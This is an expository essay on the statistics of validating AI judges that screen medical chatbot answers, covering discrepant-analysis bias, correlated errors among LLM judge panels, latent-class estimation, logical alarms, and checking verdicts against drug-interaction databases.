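A developer with little clinician time may want clinicians to read only the cases where the judge disagrees with a second reviewer, such as another model or a junior staff member. Most cases then need no further reading, but clinicians never see an unsafe answer that both reviewers miss.

Suppose the second reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.70 and the clinician settles every disagreement correctly. Ignoring false alarms, the result depends on how many of the reviewer's 30 misses are also among the judge's 40.

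| Unsafe answers | Errors independent | Reviewer's misses all among the judge's |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch | 42 | 60 |
| Only the judge catches | 18 | 0 |
| Only the reviewer catches | 28 | 10 |
| Both miss | 12 | 30 |
| In the final labels | 88 | 70 |
| Measured sensitivity | 60 / 88 = 68% | 60 / 70 = 86% |

In general, if P is the number of unsafe answers, TP the number the judge catches and M the number that both miss,

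measured sensitivity = TP / (P − M)

Since M cannot be negative, the measured figure is never below the true one. It is exact only if the reviewer catches everything the judge misses. The size of the error depends on how much the judge's and reviewer's misses overlap, and two models with similar training are likely to be closer to the 86% case than to the 68% case.

Rechecking can even make the estimate worse. If errors are independent and the developer treats the second reviewer's labels as correct, the judge catches 42 of the 70 answers the reviewer flagged, or 60%, which matches its true sensitivity. If a clinician then settles the disagreements, the estimate rises to 68%, even though every decision the clinician makes is correct.

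### The dispute over chlamydia tests

In the 1990s, microbiologists argued about this method, which they call discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. New tests could detect the DNA of *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium, in a patient's sample. The older test, growing the bacterium in culture, misses some infections. When a DNA test correctly detected one of these, researchers comparing it with culture counted the result as a false positive. They therefore retested the samples on which the two tests disagreed and corrected the labels.

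Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, published in *The Lancet*, that discrepant analysis biases estimates of sensitivity and specificity upward, even when a perfect test settles the disagreements. Defenders replied that the method's estimates of specificity were typically less biased than those from culture, and that the remaining bias was too small to matter. Hadgu (2001) rejected this defence in *Discrepant analysis* and called the method unscientific.

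The FDA had convened four of its advisory panels in February 1998 to discuss how to handle such disagreements, and in its 2007 guidance it agreed with the critics. The guidance gives a hypothetical example of 220 patients, 51 of whom have the condition. The new test and an imperfect comparison test disagree on nine patients, and a perfect test then determines whether those nine have the condition. The table compares the results with the true values.

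| | True value | Against the comparison test | After rechecking disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 44 / 51 = 86.3% | 40 / 44 = 90.9% | 45 / 46 = 97.8% |
| Specificity | 168 / 169 = 99.4% | 171 / 176 = 97.2% | 174 / 174 = 100% |
| Overall agreement | 212 / 220 = 96.4% | 211 / 220 = 95.9% | 219 / 220 = 99.5% |

In this example, rechecking brings the specificity estimate closer to the truth, as the defenders claim. But it moves the sensitivity estimate further away, mainly because both tests missed the same six patients. For a judge that screens medical answers, missing a danger is usually more serious than raising a false alarm, so a method that improves the specificity estimate but worsens the sensitivity estimate is a poor choice.

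The FDA also points out that settling the disagreements by coin flip would raise the apparent agreement. Rechecking can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, because nobody rechecks the agreements. In the FDA's example, coin flips would settle about half of the nine disagreements in the new test's favour and raise agreement from 95.9% to about 98%.

The practice has continued despite the criticism. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), researchers testing a chlamydia test in Fiji did no further testing when it agreed with an established one. When the two disagreed, they ran a third test and used the result that two of the three tests gave. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* (2023) took a sounder approach, investigating disagreements and reporting the findings but leaving the original performance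 figures unchanged.

A test can also help to make its own labels when it is one of several tests that vote on them. The review *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (2019) describes a comparison of four DNA tests by Chernesky and colleagues, who counted a patient as infected if at least two of the four were positive. A test's own positive result therefore counted as one of the two needed to confirm it. Labels set by a majority vote of AI models have the same flaw if the judge being evaluated is one of the voters.

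### Checking some of the agreements

The clearest sign of discrepant analysis in a report on an AI judge is that clinicians read only the disputed cases. Another is an agreement figure that rises "after adjudication". Adjudication causes bias when it settles disagreements between the judge and the existing labels, because clinicians then recheck only the labels that differ from the judge's verdict. It is harmless when it settles a disagreement between two clinicians who have not seen that verdict, as at Mayo Clinic.

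Some reports instead give the share of disagreements between the judge and an older set of labels in which clinicians sided with the judge, for example 80%. According to the FDA, such a recheck can show which of two methods is right more often, provided that a true reference standard settles the cases. It cannot show by how much, or give the judge's sensitivity. The judge may be right in most of the disagreements and still miss dozens of cases that the old labels also missed.

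The remedy is to have clinicians read some of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits Meier (1998) with proposing to recheck all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and shows how to calculate sensitivity, specificity and confidence intervals from the results. The FDA likewise considers the estimates unbiased only if the recheck covers at least some of the agreements and uses a reference standard.

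In the less favourable of the two cases above, if we assume for simplicity that neither the judge nor the second reviewer raises any false alarms, both pass the same 930 answers, of which 30 are unsafe. A clinician who reads a random 310 of these would expect to find 10 unsafe answers. Multiplying by three gives an estimate of 30 shared misses, which brings the estimated total of unsafe answers to 100 and the judge's estimated sensitivity back to its true value of 60%. The clinician could easily find 6 or 14 by chance, and the estimate would then be 68% or 54%. Both are still much closer to the truth than the 86% that the developer would have reported after rechecking only the disagreements.

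## Agreement among several AI judges

To avoid having a model grade its own answers, a developer can send them to judges from several companies. Models have individual biases, such as favoring long answers or their own company's style, and a vote may cancel these out. Agreement among judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is good evidence that an answer is safe only if the judges make their mistakes on different answers.

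### What a vote adds

Suppose three judges are each right 91.5% of the time, like the judge in the 1,000-answer example, and are equally likely to err on any answer. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them happen to err on the same answer, so it is right about 98% of the time:

0.915³ + 3 × 0.915² × 0.085 = 0.980

If the three always err on the same answers, the majority is right 91.5% of the time and two of the judges add nothing.

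The less accurate panel shows the higher agreement. Two judges with independent errors agree on 0.915² + 0.085² = 84% of answers, while two with fully shared errors agree on 100%. For pass-or-fail verdicts, an exact formula links agreement to shared error. If e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates and d is the share of answers on which they disagree, then

share of answers that both get wrong = (e₁ + e₂ − d) / 2

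For judges with fixed error rates, less disagreement means more shared error. A developer without labels knows only the disagreement rate, d. If two judges disagree on 5% of answers, each might be wrong on 2.5%, with no shared errors, or each might be wrong on 8.5%, with both wrong on 6%.

Even if the judges' errors are independent, the 98% figure overstates how well a safety panel would perform, because real judges err more on some kinds of answers than on others. The judge in the example catches 60% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones. If three such judges erred independently within each group, their majority vote would catch about 65 of the 100 unsafe answers, compared with 60 for one judge, and would cut false alarms from 45 to about 7. For subtle dangers that each judge catches only 40% of the time, a majority vote would catch 35%, fewer than one judge alone.

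### How much error models share

If Li, Akhtar and colleagues are right about shared ignorance, judges will often make the same mistakes. Research outside medicine gives some idea of how often they do.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers to mark the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers that matched the marking model's own were counted as correct.

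Two pass-or-fail judges that are both wrong necessarily give the same verdict, so the 60% figure has no direct equivalent for them. The relevant measure is how often they err on the same cases, compared with what their accuracies would produce by chance. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that reduces to this for two possible verdicts:

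error overlap = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two judges would agree if they were independent, given their accuracy. For two judges that are each 91.5% accurate, it is 84.4%. If they actually agree on 95% of answers, their overlap is 0.68 on a scale from 0 (independence) to 1 (complete overlap). The calculation requires each judge's accuracy, which has to be measured against labels.

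Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). A judge from another company may therefore still have this bias.

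The models in both studies are now old, but the pattern has persisted. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three recent language models as judges alongside two classifiers, which return probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts and write no reasoning. Despite this difference, on the errors about which one classifier was most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same vendors also repeated those errors.

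On all seven sets of texts that people had mostly rated on graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. The labels may explain part of this gap, because an apparent error shared by every judge is sometimes just a different reading of the scale. Most of the judges gave lower scores than the human raters on nearly all of these sets, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could produce such a pattern.

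### Nine judges worth two votes

The most direct measurement of what a panel is worth comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who assembled nine judges from seven model families. To express their shared errors as a number of votes, Kohli borrowed a formula from survey sampling. If k judges have equally variable errors and the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then averaging their votes reduces the random variation only as much as this number of independent votes would:

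effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

φ was 0.39 on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The nine judges were therefore worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and that of a simulated panel whose judges kept their individual error patterns but voted independently.

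| Dataset | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (pick the likelier explanation) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (pick the better answer) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

Some sentences are hard for everyone, which would lead judges to make the same errors even without shared training. To account for this, the simulation grouped sentences by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 14% with finer groups. The human majority is a debatable standard for contested sentences, but RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers, gave almost the same number of effective votes (2.0).

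The usual remedies for correlated judges did little. Limiting the panel to one judge per family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, and the most strongly correlated pair came from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation. The comparison with the best single judge somewhat understates the value of panels, because a developer needs labels to know which judge is best. Without labels, using a panel at least protects the developer from picking the worst judge.

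Unanimity is evidence that the judges are right, but much weaker evidence than it seems. The nine judges were right on 90.9% of the MNLI items on which they all agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. If the judges' errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the unanimous items rather than 9.1%. A single model's agreement with itself is no safer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) found that when a model gave the same answer to a medical exam question eight times out of eight, that answer was wrong 13.4% of the time.

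### Panels on medical answers

A panel of AI judges can fail on a medical task when the judges disagree, as well as when they agree on a wrong label. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used three small open models to label chatbot answers to simulated mental-health patients. The labels recorded whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, seeing a clinician, or getting tests or seeing a specialist, but not whether the advice was right. The average kappa between judges was 0.118, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

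Much of the disagreement came from a Llama model that answered yes to the first two questions in nearly every case. It agreed with another judge, OLMo, on only 16% of answers about seeing a clinician. One of the two must be wrong whenever they disagree, so disagreement on 84% of cases means their average error rate was at least 42%. This reveals a problem even without labels from a clinician. On tests and specialists, the same two judges agreed 97.6% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because almost every label was no and they didn't agree on the few exceptions.

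The choice of judge could also reverse a finding. OLMo's judgments showed one chatbot recommending a visit more often to patients whose messages lacked detail, while those of a third judge, Qwen, showed it doing so less often. Both results were statistically significant. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing their agreement, which is a good way to catch such failures. But these judges had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, so the kappa of 0.118 is weak evidence about stronger ones.

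Stronger judges agree much more, but their agreement can still mislead. Afrasyab had judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google assess whether chatbot replies dealt properly with missing information. On average, a pair of judges agreed on 88% of replies, and kappa for the whole panel was 0.65. All four judges passed 31 of the 50 replies that clinicians also read. The stricter of the two outside clinicians rejected 8 of those 31, and the more lenient one rejected 5.

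The judges mostly erred by being too lenient, so a stricter voting rule helped. When a reply needed approval from at least two of the four judges, 16 replies passed wrongly, according to the stricter clinician's labels. Requiring all four to approve reduced that to 8. Fifty replies are too few to establish which rule is best. Identifying the judges' leniency also required the clinicians' labels.

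### A jury calibrated on expert scores

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored diagnoses for 300 South African hospital cases from 1 to 5 on four criteria: the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and patient safety. The final score was the average of the three models' scores. Before calibration, this average was about 0.9 to 1.3 points below the expert panels' score, depending on the criterion.

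The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that converts each judge's scores into the scores that experts would be expected to give. The curve can take any shape that never falls, so it can correct a judge that is too strict but cannot rank a diagnosis above one that the judge scored higher.

After calibration, the jury's ranking of the top eight sources of diagnoses closely matched the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.82). The "excellent agreement" the study reports is strongest for such rankings. For individual diagnoses, a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses ranged from 0.36 for patient safety to 0.54 for the main diagnosis. A second set of expert panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses and agreed no better with the first experts, with values of 0.15 to 0.41. The jury may therefore be about as good as another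 panel at scoring diagnoses, though 30 diagnoses give only a rough comparison.

This result depended on a lot of clinician work. Panels of two physicians examined each of the 300 cases, agreed on a diagnosis and wrote down their reasoning. They then scored 330 diagnoses for the calibration. The jury received the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer whenever it scored a case. It then scored about 3,000 diagnoses, all for the same 300 cases. This raised the number of scored diagnoses per case from about one to about eleven, but the study doesn't show that the jury could judge cases no expert had seen.

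The jury also made few severe errors. Of the diagnoses that the experts considered risky, it rated only 4.2% at least three points safer than they had, compared with 16.7% for the second set of panels. But the 16.7% comes from the few risky diagnoses among the 30 that those panels rescored, and the jury's figure comes from its uncalibrated scores. Those scores are about a point too low, so they will rarely overrate safety by three points, and the rate could be higher after calibration. The jurors also tended to make severe errors on the same diagnoses. Eight diagnoses had a severe error from at least one juror, and five of those had one from at least two. Averaging the three scores still left four severe errors.

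Rouillard and colleagues found no sign that jurors favoured diagnoses from their own company's models. On the five-point scale, the difference was at most 0.04 points, and every confidence interval included zero. Afrasyab did find an association between sharing a company and more lenient judgements. GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies to be overconfident, while judges from the other three companies put the figure at 30% on average. GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every chatbot, which explains part of this gap, but about 10 percentage points remained after allowing for that. Across all four companies, the association had a p-value of 0.04, the lowest the test could give with four judges. Both results may be right, because Rouillard's jurors compared each diagnosis with an expert's answer, which leaves less room for a model's own preferences than deciding unaided whether a reply is cautious enough.

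### Estimating accuracy from disagreements

Most developers have no expert panels to calibrate against. Under certain assumptions, statisticians can estimate the accuracy of each test from the pattern of disagreements between tests alone. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) sets out the best-known version of this method for medical tests. It requires at least as many known quantities as unknown ones.

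When two AI judges read the same answers, each answer falls into one of four groups: both judges flag it, only judge A does, only judge B does, or neither does. The four counts must add up to the total number of answers, so only three of them are independent. Three counts cannot determine the five unknowns, which are each judge's sensitivity and specificity and the prevalence of unsafe answers.

Suppose the same two judges also read answers from an older chatbot that gives unsafe answers more often. If each judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both chatbots, this adds three independent numbers but only one unknown, the prevalence of unsafe answers from the older chatbot. There are now six independent numbers for six unknowns, so the equations can be solved. Adding a third judge also makes the equations solvable with a single chatbot, because three judges produce eight counts,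 which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

Each equation has the same form. If π is the prevalence, the share of answers that both judges flag is

π × sensitivity A × sensitivity B + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity A) × (1 − specificity B)

Multiplying the two sensitivities assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the truth is fixed. Judge B must be no more likely to miss an unsafe answer when judge A has missed it, and the same must hold for false alarms on safe answers. The two chatbots must also differ in their prevalence of unsafe answers. Finally, the judges must do better than chance, because otherwise the equations have a second solution in which safe and unsafe are swapped.

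*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, by Dawid and Skene (1979), applies the same idea to any number of raters and categories. The calculation can start from majority-vote labels, which give a rough error rate for each judge. It uses those rates to estimate the probability that each answer is unsafe, giving more weight to the judges that seem more accurate. It then re-estimates the error rates from these probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The usual form of the method also assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

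Shared errors can make the estimates badly wrong. In the table, both judges have a true sensitivity of 60% and a true specificity of 95%. One chatbot gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and the other 40%. Each column shows what the two-chatbot method would estimate from unlimited data.

| | Truth | Errors independent | Three quarters of misses shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
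| Specificity | 95% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Unsafe answers, newer chatbot | 10% | 10% | 6.8% | 10.5% |
| Unsafe answers, older chatbot | 40% | 40% | 27% | 27% |

When the judges share all their errors, they never disagree, and the method's only better-than-chance solution is that both are perfect. The case where they share three quarters of their misses is more realistic and perhaps more dangerous. The method counts most of the shared misses as safe answers that both judges rightly passed, so it overestimates sensitivity by 25 points. The solution fits all six numbers exactly, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

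The Dawid-Skene method is more sophisticated than a simple majority vote but can be less accurate. In Kohli's experiment, its labels were right on 70.7% of MNLI items, compared with 72.0% for the majority vote. It did slightly better than the majority vote on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%), and on the other two datasets the difference was at most 0.1 points.

An obvious response is to include the dependence in the model. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) does this, on the grounds that overlapping training data, shared architectures and reused prompts link nearly all the judges. But this adds unknowns. With two judges and two chatbots, the data supply six numbers, and adding one unknown for shared misses and one for shared false alarms brings the unknowns to eight. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem, because a model that permits every possible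 pattern of dependence always has about twice as many unknowns as the data supply numbers. The researcher therefore has to assume something about how judges err together, and that assumption is hard to check without labels. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that methods using a random sample of correct labels avoid this problem, because they depend on how the sample was drawn rather than on how the judge errs.

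*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines what can be learned from judges' scores without labels or any assumption of independence. If a pass-or-fail judge has the same error rates on every chatbot, and flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones, then a chatbot with more flags is less safe. The developer can therefore rank the chatbots, but generally cannot tell how many unsafe answers any of them gives, however many judges it uses. With three or more score levels, even the ranking can be impossible to determine. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that resemble them, which also makes the assumption of equal error rates doubtful.

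### Logical alarms

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, works out what the judges' verdicts rule out, without estimating accuracy. If two judges disagree about an answer, they can't both be perfect. The same logic applies to any required standard. For each possible number of unsafe answers, the developer checks whether all the judges could meet the standard. If there is no number for which they all could, at least one judge falls short.

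Suppose the standard is to catch at least 90% of unsafe answers and pass at least 90% of safe ones. Of the same 1,000 answers, judge A flags 105 and judge B flags 400. Judge A can have caught at most 105 unsafe answers, so it can meet the standard only if there are no more than 116. Judge B can meet it only if there are at least 334, since with fewer it would have flagged more than 10% of the safe answers. Both conditions can't be true, so at least one judge fails the standard. This check requires no labels and no assumption that the judges are independent.

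Comparing only totals can miss some conflicts. If two judges each flag 105 answers, their totals are compatible with both being perfect, even if they flag entirely different answers. Corrada-Emmanuel also describes a stronger version that compares verdicts answer by answer. It would trigger the alarm here, because two judges can't each catch 90% of the unsafe answers without overlapping, and if there were no unsafe answers, each would have flagged 10.5% of the safe ones.

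An alarm doesn't identify the faulty judge. The test also assumes that every case has a right answer, which is questionable when physicians disagree about a reply, so the test itself may be at fault. The developer can add a set of proposed labels as if it were another judge, but if that sets off the alarm, logic can't determine whether the labels or the judges are wrong.

The absence of an alarm proves even less. If both judges flag the same 105 answers, both would be perfect if exactly those 105 were unsafe. So no alarm can sound, whatever standard the judges are held to, even if 45 of the flags are false and both judges have passed the same 40 unsafe answers.

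## Checking verdicts against databases, literature and patient records

A proxy check compares an AI judge with something easier to obtain than clinician labels, such as a drug database. If two judges pass the same unsafe answers, comparing their verdicts won't reveal the mistakes. Checking the answers against a drug database might, because it contains information that the judges did not produce, and a developer can do this without a clinician.

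Researchers already use databases as reference standards. *A scoping review on generative AI and large language models* lists databases such as Lexicomp, along with expert opinion, among the standards for models that assist clinical decisions. More recently, Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026) used the interaction checker in UpToDate, a clinical reference service, as the standard for evaluating ChatGPT-5 in intensive care (*Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*).

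### Checking one claim at a time

An answer usually makes several claims, but a database entry usually covers only one. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient on the anticoagulant apixaban that celecoxib relieves arthritis pain, that people take it once or twice a day, and that combining the two drugs needs no precautions. The tester splits the answer into its three claims and looks for an entry on each. An interaction database has nothing on the first two, but its entry on the combination recommends monitoring the patient. The tester records a conflict if the judge passed the third claim and a match if the judge flagged it.

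The tester should report separate counts of matches, conflicts and claims with no entry. If the judge grades whole answers, it also has to grade each claim, or the tester needs a rule for combining the results for individual claims, such as treating an answer as unsafe if an entry contradicts any of its claims.

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CHECK that refines these counts. A language model answers whether the database supports each statement and whether the database contradicts it. A statement that the database only supports is a fact, and one that it only contradicts is a hallucination. If the model answers yes to both questions, CHECK records a judgment error, which may point to an inconsistency in the database. If it answers no to both, CHECK records a coverage gap.

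To test the system, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials, using three kinds of material.

| Material given to the model | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judgment error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial title only | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| Full registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| Structured summary | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The separate count for coverage gaps matters most in the first row. Even if every "fact" and "hallucination" label is correct, the true hallucination rate for answers based on the title alone could be from 31% to 62%.

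A claim can also seem to have no entry because the matching failed. A search for Zestril will find nothing in a database that lists the drug only under its generic name, lisinopril. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues had people review 20 coverage gaps, and many were true statements that the database supported in different words. The 20 were not a random sample, so they don't show how common this is. To find out, a tester should read a random sample of the claims with no entry.

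Splitting answers into single claims can also go wrong. The CHECK team found that Llama 3.3 70B produced wordy and duplicate claims, so they used GPT-4 for this step.

### What each source can confirm

| Source | What it can confirm | What it cannot confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction database | That its editors consider a combination risky | That an unlisted combination is safe |
| Official drug label | Approved uses, doses and warnings | Whether an unapproved use is appropriate |
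| Diagnosis code | That someone recorded a diagnosis | That the diagnosis was right, or how urgently the patient needed care |
| Clinical guideline | The recommended care for a typical patient | The right care for a patient whose situation it does not cover |
| Cited paper | That the paper exists and what it reports | That the finding is correct, current or relevant to the patient |
| Patient's record | What staff wrote down | What nobody wrote down, or whether an entry is accurate |
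| Specialist's recorded answer | What one specialist advised | That different advice would be wrong |

The sources differ in how much interpretation they require. Looking up a maximum dose on a drug label takes little, but deciding whether a paper supports a claim takes a lot. If a language model does the interpreting, its errors end up in the reference labels.

### Whether the source is independent of the judge

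A database is most useful when its errors have different causes from the judge's. A database's editor may leave out an interaction because the evidence seems weak, and a judge may miss one because it was rare in the training text. If the causes are unrelated, the database and the judge will seldom be wrong about the same interaction.

CHECK's best result shows how a model can undermine this independence. A Llama model wrote the structured summaries from the trial registry. Llama 3.3 70B then answered questions using those summaries and judged its own answers against them. The 0.3% hallucination rate therefore shows that the answers agreed with the summaries. If a summary misreported a trial, the answer would probably repeat the error and the judge would label it a fact. People compared some summaries with the registry and reviewed some of the judge's verdicts, which reduces this risk but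 does not remove it.

A judge may also have learned the source during training. Drug labels, abstracts of medical papers and free websites are likely to be in a large model's training text. The judge will then tend to repeat the source's errors, and it will probably do better on claims that the source covers than on others. To detect this, an evaluator can compare how often the judge agrees with older entries and with entries added after its training data ended. A large drop on the newer entries suggests that the judge was recalling the older ones, although newer entries may also be harder because they concern newer drugs.

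If the judge can search the database while grading, its agreement with the database mainly shows that it can find and read an entry. This is useful to know if the hospital will use the judge with the same database, but it is little evidence of how the judge handles claims with no entry. The tester should also run the judge with database access turned off.

Another test is to change the entries a judge consults and see whether its verdicts change. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, tried this on a system that writes answers about rare neuromuscular diseases from a database of published evidence. They inserted 15 false statements into its evidence. The system still answered correctly in 12 cases, gave a mixed answer in one and repeated the falsehood in two. Both repeated falsehoods concerned treatment, and one was that corticosteroids, a standard treatment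 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are contraindicated in that disease. This system is not a judge, but a judge that consults a faulty entry could make the same mistake.

Two databases are not always independent checks. According to *Potential drug–drug interactions of frequently prescribed medications in long COVID*, Drugs.com draws on several other databases, including Micromedex. If both list an interaction, the Drugs.com listing may come from Micromedex.

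### Claims with no entry

Coverage is the share of cases on which a reference source has anything to say. Suppose a faultless database covers 60% of the claims and the judge agrees with it on 90% of those. The judge is then right on 54% of all claims and wrong on 6%, and nothing is known about the other 40%. If it is wrong on all of those, its accuracy is 54%. If it is right on all of them, its accuracy is 94%. With coverage c and agreement a,

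c × a ≤ accuracy ≤ c × a + (1 − c)

The gap between the two limits is 1 − c, so it depends only on coverage. Checking ten times as many claims from the same chatbot would not narrow it.

Errors in the database widen the range. If 5% of the entries used are wrong and the verdicts are pass or fail, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95% on covered claims, and from 51% to 97% on all claims.

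The judge may well do worse on the claims with no entry, because databases cover well-known dangers best, and a judge is most likely to have learned those same dangers. In the 1,000-answer example, the judge flags 60 of the 100 unsafe answers. Suppose the database has entries for 50 of the 100 unsafe answers, and the judge flags 45 of those but only 15 of the other 50. Using only the answers with entries, the developer would measure a sensitivity of 90%, although the true figure is 60%.

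Coverage can be low even in authoritative texts. *MedProbeBench* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) split 50 chapters of the World Health Organization's tumour classification into 5,133 claims, of which only 2,203 (42.9%) cited a source. A judge that agreed with the literature on 90% of the cited claims could be right on anywhere from 39% to 96% of all the claims. Most of the uncited claims are probably uncontroversial, since the researchers say that definitions, codes and descriptions typically carry no citation. The chapters also cover some subjects thinly. Only 100 of the 5,133 claims concern treatment, so even perfect agreement would be weak evidence that a judge can assess treatment advice.

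A clinician can narrow the range by reading a random sample of the claims with no entry. If the judge is right on 70 of 100 such claims in the first example, its estimated overall accuracy is 54% + 0.40 × 70% = 82%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

A missing database entry isn't evidence that a combination is safe. According to the definitions in *Retrospective cohort observation on psychotropic drug-drug interaction and identification utility*, Lexicomp's A rating means that the drugs have no known interaction, whereas "unknown" on Drugs.com means that no information is available. A blank search result could mean either, or that the database doesn't include the drug. *Concomitant Administration of Psychotropic and Prostate Cancer Drugs* reports that 43 psychotropic drugs were missing from Drugs.com.

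Counting blanks as safe also rewards a judge for missing dangers. When a dangerous combination is absent from the database, the tester records a false alarm if the judge flags it and a correct pass if the judge misses it.

### How far drug-interaction databases disagree

The leading interaction databases disagree so much that a judge's score can depend on which one the tester picks. The examples so far don't reflect this, because they mostly treat the database as correct.

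Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting drug pairs. Only 107 pairs (9.4%) appeared in all three, and 799 (69.9%) appeared in just one.

Even when all three listed a pair, they often rated it differently. They gave the same severity to 39 of the 107 pairs, and kappa was 0.16 for severity and 0.06 for the recommended action. Micromedex rated 65 of the pairs as major, compared with 17 in Lexicomp and 24 in Drugs.com. Micromedex rated the cholesterol drug atorvastatin with the anticoagulant dabigatran as major and recommended avoiding the combination, while the other two rated it minor and recommended no action.

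Studies of other drugs and databases found much the same:

- Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, looked up six common antidepressants in five databases. Depending on the antidepressant, all five agreed on only 12% to 20% of the drugs that at least one listed as interacting with it.
- *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* found 1,684 interactions in three databases, of which 18.9% appeared in all three. Stockley's rated 37.4% of its interactions as severe, while MediQ rated only 0.9% of its own that way.
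- *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* compared whole databases instead of the drugs of particular patients. Of 121,351 pairs, 78% appeared in only one database. Part of this is a difference in scope, since Micromedex covered about twice as many ingredients as either of the others.

High agreement between databases can be misleading if it comes mostly from drug pairs for which neither lists an interaction, just as a judge that never flags anything can have high raw agreement when most cases have nothing to flag. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that Drugs.com and WebMD agreed on 77.2% of 19,652 drug pairs, but in 90.6% of those agreements, neither listed an interaction. Among the 5,902 pairs that at least one of them listed, they agreed on the severity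 of only 24%.

Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement between databases to differences in sources, inclusion criteria and update schedules, and *An Assessment of Different Decision Support Software* adds that databases accept different levels of risk. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that most entries are wrong. A database that lists every theoretical interaction and one that lists only those likely to harm patients can both serve their purpose. Some of the disagreement also arises because researchers have to convert each database's ratings to a common scale to compare them.

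Evidence is mixed on whether databases agree more about the most dangerous combinations. An older comparison, *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank*, found that the commercial database Multum contained 91% of a reference set of high-severity interactions. In the antidepressant study, however, at least one of the five databases rated roughly 450 to 565 interactions per drug as severe, and all five agreed on only 6 to 24 of those.

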